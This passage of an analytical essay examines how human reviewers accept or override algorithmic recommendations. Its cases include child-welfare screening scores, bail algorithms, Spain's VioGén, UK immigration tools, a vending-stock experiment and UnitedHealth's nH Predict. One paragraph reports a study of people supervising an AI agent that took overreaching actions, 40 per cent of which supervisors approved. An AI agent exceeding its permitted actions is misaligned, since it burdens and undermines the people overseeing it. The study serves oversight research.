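The main evidence on the other side comes from child welfare. In August 2016, Allegheny County introduced the screening tool that Green mentions as a partial exception to his argument. Hotline workers take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. The tool searches public records and gives each call a score from 1 to 20. If it predicts a very high risk that a child will be removed from home, it flags the case, and workers then need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

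The county later discovered that some scores had been calculated from wrong data, because database queries had returned zeros where a family had a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls up to December 2017 and compared them with the scores staff had seen.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of flagged cases overall, but only 57 per cent of those flagged in error. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls scored between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and around 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases in that range. So the staff seem to have noticed real problems, though here too the outcome is known only for investigated cases.

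The 57 per cent figure can also be read less favourably, because staff still investigated most of the wrongly flagged families. Some of these investigations may have been justified, since a family can need a visit without deserving the highest score. But Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed the data, allowing for the type of allegation and the individual worker, and found a slight tendency to follow wrong flags. Their estimate implies that a wrong flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation, though the margin of error just includes no effect.

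They also point out that which cases the fault affected depended partly on the family's history, so staff may have treated these cases differently for reasons other than noticing a bad score. The results on fairness were more favourable to the staff. Racial and economic disparities were substantially smaller in the staff's decisions than they would have been if the county had simply followed the tool.

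The bail and hotline studies conflict less than they appear to. In Allegheny, a "wrong" score was one that differed from what the tool would have calculated with correct data, and staff could open the same records and see what the tool had missed. The bail algorithm was working as intended, so judges had to predict human behaviour better than it did. People may be fairly good at noticing a malfunction but poor at improving on a sound forecast.

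### When staff explain a score away

Reviewers can also override recommendations out of habit, with little regard to the case. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied this in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), using transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The recordings are older than the article and date from soon after the county introduced its tool. Teams discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment and decided which to investigate. Some teams, chosen at random, could look up a risk score after reaching an initial view.

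Caseworkers accepted the score without question if it matched their own view. They ignored it if it was in the middle of the range, and one called 12 "a very neutral number for me". If it contradicted their view, they looked for a reason why the tool was wrong, such as that it gave too much weight to the past or to alcohol, or that it could not take account of the latest report. Only two decisions changed after a team saw the score, and Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between scores and decisions overall.

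Some of the teams' criticisms were fair, because the tool did not use the current report. Others came from misunderstanding the tool. For example, caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but this tool did not use criminal records. Several people admitted that they had not read the training materials or did not know which data went into the score.

The study did not measure what happened to the children, so we cannot judge from it whether the teams were right to keep their decisions. But it shows that refusals can be frequent and well argued without much evidence to support them. Also, if a team was mistaken and the score agreed with it, the score would only have made the team more confident.

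### Information, time and feedback

A reviewer is more likely to find errors if she has information that the software lacks. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this is a large part of why the hotline staff did well. The staff heard the call and could check the original records, so they did not depend on the faulty data. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and others in which software predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when they also had contextual information about the patient.

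Extra information is not enough, though. The weaker bail judges had the same reports as the better ones, but using them made their decisions worse. An organisation could tell its reviewers which additional facts have proved useful. A fact that is consistently useful could go into the algorithm instead, as Angelova and colleagues suggest.

Reviewers also need time to examine each case. In Douglas County the teams spent about 12 minutes on an average report and up to 40 on a difficult one. The bail judges generally made up their minds from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and included few if any questions to the defendant. They therefore had little opportunity to learn anything that might have justified an override. Hearings this short are a poor test of what careful judgement can add, although we can't conclude that more time would have made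 the judges as good as the hotline staff, because the tasks differ in many other ways.

Previous practice may matter as well. The hotline staff had learned to assess families before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have always had a score, would notice the same errors. (How an organisation can keep these skills alive is a question for later.)

Feedback is probably the hardest thing to provide. A judge may hear when someone she released commits a violent crime, but she will never learn that someone she detained would have been harmless. Over a career, this would teach her to be too cautious. The reaction to a single shocking case also shows how badly people can learn from the feedback they do get. Angelova and colleagues recommend giving judges regular information about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, especially about features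 that the algorithm leaves out. That would help, but it would not cover the defendants who were detained.

A large court can get around the problem by comparing judges who receive similar cases, as the study did. This method needs a lot of data. Even after excluding judges with fewer than 100 cases, the authors could not reliably rank individuals, so an office with five reviewers cannot use it. Such an office could instead plant known errors among real recommendations and see which reviewers find them.

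### Explanations

An explanation may help a reviewer see where software went wrong. The Allegheny tool showed only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if it had also displayed the data behind the score, staff might have spotted the false zeros and reported the fault. But staff might equally have trusted the neat summary, stopped opening the original records and missed more errors.

The studies they review found that explanations can both help and mislead people. People tend to think a system is more accurate if they can easily understand its explanations, whether or not it is. In a study of Facebook's News Feed, explanations helped users understand how the system worked but didn't help them tell whether a particular result was correct. Other experiments found that explanations could lead people to trust a system too much. Similarly, in the antidepressant experiment described earlier,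 simple explanations made wrong advice more harmful.

Whether a reviewer can check the information she is given probably matters more than how much of it she gets. For example, a hotline worker can compare the claim "This family has no previous referrals" with the file in a few seconds. She can check much less with a list of the factors that contributed most to a score, unless she also knows what values the tool used.

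Another option is to ask the reviewer for her own decision before she sees the recommendation, but Fogliato and colleagues report mixed results from experiments with this approach. Douglas County used a version of it, and its teams then mostly defended the decisions they had already made.

None of the bail or child welfare studies tested language models, which can give several paragraphs of fluent reasons for any recommendation. If easily understood explanations increase trust regardless of accuracy, these systems could make automation bias worse. But a reviewer can also ask a language model where it found a fact and then check it. I expect the effect to depend on whether she has the time and the source documents to do so, but the evidence from risk scores is not enough to tell.

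### Why pilots have less freedom to decline

Some professions have decided that people should usually not be allowed to decline. Aviation made this rule for one kind of instruction, partly because of a collision over southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002.

A Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same altitude. Both carried collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. A Swiss air traffic controller, who was working alone and noticed the danger late, told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the jet's onboard system issued an instruction to climb. Its crew followed the controller and descended, while the cargo crew followed their own system and also descended. The planes collided near the town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board.

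The Russian crew had to decline one of two instructions, and the rules at the time were not clear enough about which one. The International Civil Aviation Organization later made it explicit that pilots must follow the onboard system even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

There are good reasons for giving crews so little discretion. They have seconds to act and cannot investigate which instruction is better. At Überlingen, the controller did not know what instructions the onboard systems had given the pilots. Most importantly, the system works only if both crews obey it, because one crew's refusal can make the other crew's obedience fatal. A bail judge could safely take an hour to decide on an override, and her decision would not have this effect on her colleagues' cases. Überlingen is therefore a strong argument for fixed rules in emergencies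 that require coordination, but it offers little support for them in a courtroom or a job centre.

### Should organisations restrict refusals?

The case for restricting discretion in ordinary decisions rests mainly on results like those from bail. If nine in ten judges do worse than the algorithm, most defendants and potential victims would be better off if judges followed it. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating decisions at the judges' existing release rates would prevent about 300 incidents of misconduct a year in this one city. A more sophisticated algorithm would have outperformed an estimated 95 per cent of judges. Anyone who defends discretion has to explain why it justifies allowing these incidents.

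Restricting overrides would also constrain the judges who do better than the algorithm. This is not a decisive objection, because those judges are a small minority and hard to identify. Capping the number of overrides would not help, since better and weaker judges override equally often. Paying reviewers for accuracy might help, if the organisation could measure it.

A stronger reply is that the comparison assumes the algorithm works. In Allegheny the data were wrong, and a rule requiring staff to follow the score would have carried the error into the decision about every affected family. An average over normal years gives little weight to such a failure, and the people who write the rule can't know in advance when one will happen.

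Restriction could also make the algorithm's errors harder to find. The bail study could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved only because some judges released people whom others would have kept in jail. If every judge followed the algorithm, nobody would observe how the defendants it rates as high-risk behave when free, so its errors about them could go undetected for years. An agency could release some of them at random to find out, but few agencies would want to defend that decision if one of them committed a serious crime.

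A reasonable compromise is to restrict the grounds for declining instead of the number of refusals. The bail judges gained nothing by giving different weights to facts the algorithm had already used. The hotline staff had good reason to depart from a score when it did not match the records. An organisation could let reviewers decline when the data are wrong or they have relevant information that the system lacks, and ask for much stronger reasons when they only disagree with the prediction.

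This would still let a judge treat a missing telephone number as relevant, but she would at least have to write down that it was her reason, so that someone could later check whether defendants without telephones miss court more often.

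## Defaults, forms and approval steps

If an office asks reviewers for a written reason only when they decline a recommendation, declining takes a minute or two longer than accepting. On a busy day, that may be enough to make an unsure reviewer accept.

### How a default works

A default influences a reviewer partly because following it takes no work and departing from it does. She may also read it as advice, assuming that whoever designed the screen had a good reason to preselect "approve". The default sets a reference point too. If the form already reads "low risk", changing it to "medium" feels more like a decision she will have to answer for than leaving it alone does.

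*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with about 74,000 participants. On average, defaults shifted choices towards the preselected option by 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In a yes-or-no choice, this is roughly equivalent to half of people taking an option when they have to ask for it and three quarters when it is preselected. Results varied a lot between studies. Several found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Defaults had more influence when people took them as advice or as the existing state of affairs.

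These studies mainly cover people choosing for themselves, for example as consumers. A reviewer decides about somebody else, many times a day and often with professional training, which could make the effect smaller or larger. Her screen also usually combines a default with a recommendation that may well be right. So an office can't work out how often its staff agree with the recommendations by subtracting 25 percentage points from its acceptance rate.

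### When nobody acts

An office has to decide what happens to a recommendation that no one has dealt with. It can take effect, wait, or go to someone else. A delay can harm a patient or someone in custody as much as a wrong decision, so waiting is not always the safest option.

A deadline makes the choice of default more important. Suppose 60 recommendations arrive each day, a reviewer has time to read 40, and she declines 10 per cent of those she reads. If unread recommendations take effect at midnight, the office records four refusals out of 60, an override rate of 6.7 per cent. If the number of recommendations doubles and she still reads 40, the rate halves, although her judgement has not changed.

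In Spain's VioGén system, the risk level set by the software stands unless a police officer changes it. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, officers fill in a form with 35 risk indicators, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, which determines her police protection. Officers can raise the level but not lower it, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. The restriction makes sense if leaving a woman in danger is much worse than protecting one who turns out not to need it.

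A 2014 study cited by Eticas found that officers left the score unchanged in 95 per cent of cases. The study predates the current form, introduced in 2019, but officials gave about the same figure more recently, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The officials also said that officers are trained in overruling the score.

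The 5 per cent figure includes only officers who thought the risk was higher than the score indicated. An officer who thinks it is lower has no way to record this, so the rate leaves out disagreements in that direction.

It also doesn't show why officers accept the rest. Professor López-Ossorio, one of the researchers behind the system, told ABC News that the tool reduces bias and that officers with a lot of experience of it tend to trust it. He may well be right, but Eticas cites a report that officers relied on the score more when the pandemic increased their workload, which experience would not explain. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Spain's interior ministry dismissed the audit because it rested on only 31 interviews. That is a fair objection to what Eticas says about women's experiences, but the 95 per cent figure did not come from those interviews.

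The women's later outcomes are more informative, though not conclusive. According to ministry figures in The Star, about 8 per cent of women rated at "negligible" risk and 14 per cent of those at "low" risk reported being harmed again. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women (56 per cent) had been at one of these two levels. Eticas' table for 2021 puts about 87 per cent of active cases at these levels, so they account for a smaller share of the killings than of the cases. The comparison is rough because the killings happened over many years, but it suggests that the score carries information about danger.

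This evidence doesn't show how many of the unchanged scores an attentive officer would have raised. The scores that officers raised are also hard to assess, because the extra protection may prevent the attack that would have proved the officers right.

### Who has to give a reason

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies fixed rules to case records and recommends people for enforcement steps, such as preparing their removal from the country. A caseworker accepts or rejects each recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International and others used freedom of information requests to obtain copies of the training manuals with many redactions.

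According to Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), caseworkers have to explain why they reject the tool's recommendation, but not why they accept it. Under the rules for preparing removals, the caseworker only has to pick a reason from a drop-down menu, and a comment is optional. She also has to update other databases so that the tool does not recommend the same person again.

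Accepting a recommendation takes some work too. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that an accepted action does not happen until staff enter it in the main casework system. Declining may therefore take little more effort than accepting, but only a rejection comes with a recorded reason.

According to the manuals, the reasons caseworkers give help identify faults in the rules or the data. A menu of reasons suits this purpose because someone can count how many caseworkers chose the same one and investigate. But it reveals only the faults that caseworkers noticed. If they accept a bad recommendation, the office has no record of what they relied on.

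Under several sets of rules, caseworkers also have only five days to change an acceptance, compared with 20 days for a rejection. Privacy International regards this as one of several features that push staff towards accepting. A more innocent explanation is that an acceptance has to become final before anyone can act on it, while a rejection can stay open without delaying anything. But a mistaken acceptance is more dangerous for the person concerned than a mistaken rejection, and caseworkers have less time to correct it.

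Under one manual, which covers rules that lead to sharing data with other government bodies, managers should alert the team responsible for the rules if "too many cases have been rejected". This could be sensible, because a sudden rise in rejections may mean a rule is faulty. But Privacy International could not find out how many is too many, and a caseworker who knows about the instruction might be reluctant to reject another case.

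The Home Office says it has no targets for acceptances or rejections and that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. The Information Commissioner accepted this explanation, but he was ruling on which documents the department could withhold and did not study how caseworkers behave. IPIC can produce reports on all activity in the tool, so the department could presumably calculate a rejection rate. But no one could tell from a very low rate alone whether the rules are accurate or caseworkers click "accept" because doing so prompts no questions.

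Counsellors in Poland's job centres had to type a justification for changing a profile, rather than choose one from a menu, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. They changed very few profiles, as described earlier. Yet in the government's own evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch reports, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

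The low override rate therefore didn't mean that staff were satisfied. But they didn't necessarily think most profiles were wrong, because a counsellor can find the whole exercise pointless and still agree that a particular applicant belongs in the second profile. The rate also doesn't show how much the typed justification mattered, since lack of time and fear of supervisors discouraged changes too.

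The rate also leaves out the workarounds mentioned earlier, in which counsellors influenced a profile through the answers they entered. Counsellors could choose from 22 fixed answers to the question about an applicant's main obstacle to finding work, according to Niklas in *Profiling the unemployed*.

There is still a good case for asking people to give reasons for their decisions. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges' decisions about defendants with identical risk scores followed racial patterns. The state did not require judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and the pattern became visible only in a later statistical study. Lumbroso, who is mainly concerned with supervising AI agents, proposes that every important choice be recorded with the condition that would have reversed it. A caseworker might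 write, "Accepted because no appeal is pending." Anyone can then check whether an appeal was pending, and if one was, the acceptance was wrong.

Requiring written reasons for every decision would treat acceptances and refusals equally, but in a busy office it would probably produce a lot of copied sentences. Asking for reasons for every refusal and a random one in 20 acceptances would take less work, and reviewers would know that they might have to explain an acceptance too.

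### Who has to approve

Some offices require a second person to approve a refusal. In Allegheny County, for example, hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate a flagged family. The second person may catch poor refusals, but will miss poor acceptances if she sees only refusals. Workers also soon learn that refusing a recommendation brings their work to a supervisor's attention and accepting it does not.

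Another Home Office tool, for reviewing the electronic tags of people on immigration bail, had approval rules that depended on the outcome. It recommended either keeping someone on an ankle tag or moving them to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner. According to Privacy International, an authorising officer had to approve a move to the handheld device. Decisions to keep the tag also went through quality checks, but the manuals do not make clear whether the checker could change them.

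The tool could not recommend ending the tracking altogether, although this was lawful and the manuals told caseworkers to consider it. It also drafted the decision, using templates that covered only the tag and the handheld device, so a caseworker who thought that tracking should end would have had to write her own. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that people come to depend on whoever prepares the draft when approving it takes less effort than going back to the records. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023, but Privacy International cites a letter from May 2024 that mentions an automated support tool in one person's case.

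The IPIC rules on data sharing are fairer because managers check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases and can reverse either. The caseworker then has no reason to prefer one answer, as long as the sample includes enough acceptances.

### An experiment with limited overrides

A large field experiment found that one kind of restriction improved refusals, although all the earlier examples suggest that making refusals harder suppresses good ones. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, worked with a Chinese retailer that runs more than 59,000 smart vending machines and uses software to decide how much of each product to stock. They randomly assigned 553 workers to one of three rules. Some could not override the software, some could override it freely, and some could reduce the quantities of at most two products per machine.

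| Rule | Inventory | Sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | 1.95% lower | 1.19% lower |
| At most two downward overrides per machine | 1.28% lower | No harm found |

Workers who could override freely reduced stock but lost sales, presumably because some of the products they cut would have sold. Workers with the limit achieved about two thirds of that reduction without losing sales.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the limit led workers to choose better products to override, rather than just to override less often. If workers had dropped overrides at random, the loss of sales should have shrunk roughly in line with the saving, to about 0.8 per cent. The researchers support their conclusion with an estimate of the local average treatment effect, which is the effect of overriding on products where the assigned rule changed the worker's choice.

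Suppose a worker wants to cut five products in one machine. She has seen two of them sit unsold for weeks and has only a hunch about the other three. If she can override freely, she cuts all five, but a limit of two forces her to rank them, and she will probably use her overrides on the two she has seen go unsold. The gains were largest for experienced workers, which fits this explanation, and for products with growing sales or high incentives.

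This result qualifies the earlier point that a cap would not separate better bail judges from weaker ones. The vending limit could help without separating better workers from weaker ones, because it made each worker choose among her own overrides. Such a choice helps only if the reasons she finds most convincing are also her best ones. A judge who puts great weight on a missing telephone number might use her two overrides on the wrong defendants.

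A quota on overrides also raises a problem of fairness that does not arise with soft drinks. If a judge has used both of her overrides by noon, she cannot use one for a defendant with a good case in the afternoon. A quota would also fit poorly with the EU AI Act, which expects reviewers of high-risk systems to be able to override an output in any particular situation. A softer version might suit courts or benefit offices better. For example, reviewers could decline as often as they like but mark the two refusals each week that they are surest of. That would at least show whether they are more often right when they are more confident.

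### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

An office can also hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own view. This keeps the software's answer from anchoring her judgment, but her own first answer may anchor it instead. Child welfare teams in Douglas County, for example, mostly defended their initial decisions.

In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with help from software. Those who had to give a provisional answer before seeing its advice agreed with the software less often, whether it was right or wrong. They found the advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. To the researchers' surprise, they did not take longer. With so few participants, this is limited evidence about time, and answering first would take longer in an office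 where reviewers currently just glance at the result.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes an experiment with 199 people in which the software's suggestion appeared only after they had made a decision, after a delay, or when they asked for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. An employer who introduces such a design should therefore expect complaints, and some staff may enter an arbitrary decision just to see the suggestion.

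Making people decide even earlier, by writing general rules in advance, seems to work less well. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, some of which went beyond what it should have done. In the initial sample of 94 people, those who had set four rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less of this overreach than those who decided case by case. The rules group had only 16 people, so the estimate is imprecise. People who decided case by case still approved 40 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

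Asking reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation is perhaps most useful on a small random sample of cases, where the extra time matters less. It would also help an office interpret its override rate. If reviewers disagree with 15 per cent of recommendations when they decide first, but override only 1 per cent in normal work, most of their potential disagreements are not leading to overrides. Some of the gap will come from reviewers who rightly change their minds when they see the recommendation. The office can estimate how much by checking whether the reviewer or the recommendation was right in the sampled cases where they disagreed.

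### Which friction improves refusals

Friction that adds the same effort to every refusal doesn't make the refusals that remain any better, unless reviewers give up their weakest ones first. Suppose reviewers in an office decline 100 recommendations, 40 of which were wrong. If friction leads them to drop justified and unjustified refusals at the same rate, about 40% of the remaining refusals will still be of wrong recommendations.

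| Invented figures | Errors corrected | Good advice rejected | Effect on total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra step | 40 | 60 | 20 more |
| A long form that halves all refusals | 20 | 30 | 10 more |
| Refusals must identify a wrong record or missing fact | 35 | 15 | 20 fewer |

The long form looks like an improvement only because these refusals did more harm than good. In an office where 70 of the 100 refusals were justified, they would prevent a net 40 errors, and the same form would reduce that to 20. An office whose refusals are harmful on balance would, in the short run, reduce errors even further by forbidding them.

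Long forms, compulsory meetings with a manager and lists of who declined most often are likely to deter sound refusals as well as mistaken ones. They discourage busy or nervous reviewers, and a nervous reviewer is no more likely to be wrong than others. Requiring a justification can have the same effect if it takes long enough to write, as may have happened in Poland.

Friction is more selective when reviewers with a good reason can get through it quickly and those without one cannot. A reviewer who has found another person's conviction in the file can name that record in ten seconds, but one with only a bad feeling will struggle to name any. This loses some good refusals, because experienced staff sometimes notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is. They need another option, such as putting the case on hold for a colleague to review, which some of the IPIC rules allow.

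An office can test a new step by introducing it for randomly chosen reviewers and checking a sample of decisions made with and without it against the full records. If the step mainly prevents correct refusals, the office should drop it, even if the override rate looks more reassuring.

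## Targets, blame and liability

Reviewers may accept recommendations they doubt even when refusals are quick to record, because a refusal can hurt their performance figures or leave them to take the blame if they turn out to be wrong.

### A model of the reviewer's choice

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows how these penalties work. A reviewer thinks there is a probability *p* that a recommendation is wrong. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she faces a penalty *F*, such as a patient's complaint. If she declines a right one, she faces a penalty *R*, such as a poor appraisal. Declining also carries a penalty *c* whether or not she is right, because she has to fill in a form or explain herself to her manager.

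Her expected cost is *pF* if she follows the recommendation and (1 − *p*)*R* + *c* if she declines it. Declining is therefore cheaper for her only when

*p* > (*R* + *c*) / (*F* + *R*).

If *F* and *R* are both 10 and *c* is zero, the threshold is 0.5, and she declines whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If *F* is 2, *R* is 10 and *c* is 1, the threshold rises to 11/12, or about 0.92. Once *c* reaches *F*, she is no better off declining the recommendation than following it, even if she knows it is wrong.

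This formula includes only the consequences for the reviewer, whereas the earlier formula for when a refusal reduces harm included harm to everyone affected. If the two kinds of mistake hurt a patient equally, a refusal helps whenever *p* is above 0.5. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.92 will still accept every recommendation that she thinks is between 50 and 92 per cent likely to be wrong.

| Reviewer's costs (invented figures) | *F* | *R* | *c* | Threshold |
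|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.92 |
| No friction | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Mistaken refusals cost her less | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Following a wrong recommendation costs her more | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Mistaken refusals cost little, following errors costs a lot | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.17 |

Changing what happens to this reviewer after a mistake helps her more than removing the form. The last row shows the opposite problem, where she declines recommendations that are probably right.

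*F* is often small because nobody traces the mistake back to her. If the penalty for following a wrong recommendation is 10 but her manager finds out only one time in five, her expected penalty is 2. A refusal is usually recorded under her name, so she is more likely to face its full consequences.

People don't calculate like this, and many also care about the person whose case they are deciding. A nurse who would feel terrible about sending a sick patient home has a higher *F* than her employer's rules imply. So two reviewers with the same manager and targets can behave quite differently.

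### nH Predict

The best-documented example of such pressure comes from naviHealth, which manages care after hospital stays for American insurers that sell Medicare Advantage, a privately run alternative to the government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth Group, the country's largest health insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

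Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, describe how the nH Predict software works. A case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, enters a patient's diagnosis and other medical problems and answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. The software compares the patient with similar people in a database of six million and estimates how long the patient will stay in a nursing home. For one man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, it estimated 17 days.

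The case manager can recommend a longer stay, but a doctor employed by naviHealth makes the final decision to continue or end payment. So both the case manager and the doctor have to agree to refuse the software's date.

There is a reasonable case for such a tool. Nursing homes used to earn more by keeping patients longer, and sometimes billed for care that patients didn't need. Most people would also rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the software was helpful and that the problem was how managers applied it.

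But length of stay depends on more than a patient's health. Someone may leave early because she cannot pay, or late because she cannot manage the stairs at home, and software that learns from past stays will learn these patterns. An estimate based on similar patients will also be too short for those sicker than average. The company could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

### The one per cent target

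Internal documents obtained by Ross and Herman show that in 2022 case managers were expected to keep their patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the software predicted. For 2023 the target was less than 1 per cent. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so if the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for just under 101.

The target was an aggregate rather than a rule for each patient, but it still left very little room for stays longer than predicted. The case manager who assessed the man with the broken shoulder had 27 patients. If the software had predicted 17 days for each of them, the total would have been 459 days, and she could have added fewer than five days across all 27. Nursing home representatives told a Senate inquiry about one patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days, but who needed intravenous medicine for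 another 16 days. Covering those extra days would have taken more than three times the case manager's allowance, unless other patients left early.

If the predictions were right on average, early departures would balance late ones, but a case manager could still miss the target by bad luck. Suppose also that actual stays vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of six days, an invented figure, and that patients recover independently of one another. A case manager with 27 such patients would exceed the 1 per cent limit about 44 per cent of the time, even if she never approved an unnecessary day. With 500 patients she would still exceed it about a quarter of the time. A target this tight measures luck as well as judgement, and the easiest way to be safe from missing it is to end some stays early.

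The consequences of missing the target are less certain, because the evidence comes mainly from former employees. They said they risked discipline, including dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for missing paperwork deadlines. She blamed the missed deadlines on her workload, and her account does not show how much the target contributed to her dismissal.

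Case managers also said that doctors rejected most of their requests for longer stays. One supervisor told staff that a doctor who kept overturning their recommendations "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A request that is likely to fail takes up a case manager's time and attracts attention without helping the patient, so she has good reason not to make it.

Patients' appeals could have changed this by creating consequences for ending a stay too soon. Lynch said her supervisor tracked how many of her patients appealed, but treated a high number as a sign that she had not explained the decision well enough. Another former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so the company could start another review.

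UnitedHealth rejects this account. It told Ross and Herman that medical directors base denials of coverage on Medicare's criteria, not on a tool or a single performance goal. A spokesperson said the 1 per cent target used company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. She said supervisors looked more closely at the reasons when the target was missed, and did not apply it to individual patients.

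The documents and the denial can both be accurate. Software can affect a final decision without making it, as the SCHUFA case showed for credit scores. If a case manager stops asking for extensions because of her target, the doctor may apply medical criteria to every case that reaches him and never hear about the patients for whom she might have asked for more time.

### The Lokken lawsuit

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. Families of UnitedHealth members sued in Minnesota in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had fractured his leg and ankle. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until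 he died.

The complaint alleges that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. As the newsletter explains, this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of denials were appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Many of the other 9,980 patients could have good cases, but those who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. A reversal shows that the decision to stop paying was wrong, but not that the software caused it.

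Judges have criticised some individual decisions outside this lawsuit. In 2019, another insurer that used naviHealth stopped paying for the care of Frances Walter, aged 85, on the 17th day of her stay, after the software had predicted 16.6 days. Her medical notes recorded severe pain and said she could not dress herself. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". The insurer made that decision before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, so the case is not evidence about the later targets.

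In the Lokken case, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the families pursue those for breach of contract and bad faith. Their insurance documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the families argue that the company used software instead. This question is narrower than whether the software was accurate, because the company could in principle break that promise even with a good algorithm.

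The families have gained access to evidence about incentives. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over performance review, pay and disciplinary records dating back to November 2017 for care coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations about this care. The company must also explain how the nH Predict tool works and whether anyone designed it to replace doctors' decisions, but it can withhold the source code and data. The magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, deferred the question of whether the tool decides coverage.

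Her order also cites a 2024 Senate staff report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is stronger evidence than a former employee's recollection, but it doesn't separate the software's effect from that of other changes when naviHealth took over the work. The discipline records could be more informative. If they show that managers disciplined staff for missing the target even when patients clearly needed the extra days, it would be hard to describe the target as just a prompt to look more closely.

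In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group still denies the main allegations. In August it had asked, in *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), to add a defence based on the filed rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

On 1 September, the court allowed the change and moved a deadline for the families' expert evidence to 14 October (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). It also told both sides to propose new dates for later steps. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued in May, had given the families until the end of 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action and had ruled out a trial before about December 2027, but those dates may now slip.

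Under Medicare rules in force since 2024, insurers may use software to help predict a length of stay, but the regulator told Ross and Herman that the prediction alone cannot justify ending payment. This restricts the reasons an insurer can give for a denial. A performance target can still influence which cases staff choose to contest.

### Paying people to check

If a target can discourage people from using their own judgement, a payment might encourage them to use it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Thinking Pays Off* and found that the effect depends on what the payment rewards.

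They begin with a model that is close to the one above but concerns the effort of working out an answer. A person earns γ for a correct decision and loses β for a wrong one, and solving the problem herself costs her λ in effort. She does best for herself by accepting the software's answer whenever

*P*(software is right) ≥ *P*(she is right) − λ / (γ + β).

Suppose she gains 10 from a correct decision, loses 10 from a wrong one and gives up 2 in effort to solve the problem herself. The last term is then 0.1. She will accept advice that is right 75 per cent of the time even if she would be right 84 per cent of the time on her own. She knows that she is more accurate, but the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to her. Training her to recognise automation bias would not change this calculation.

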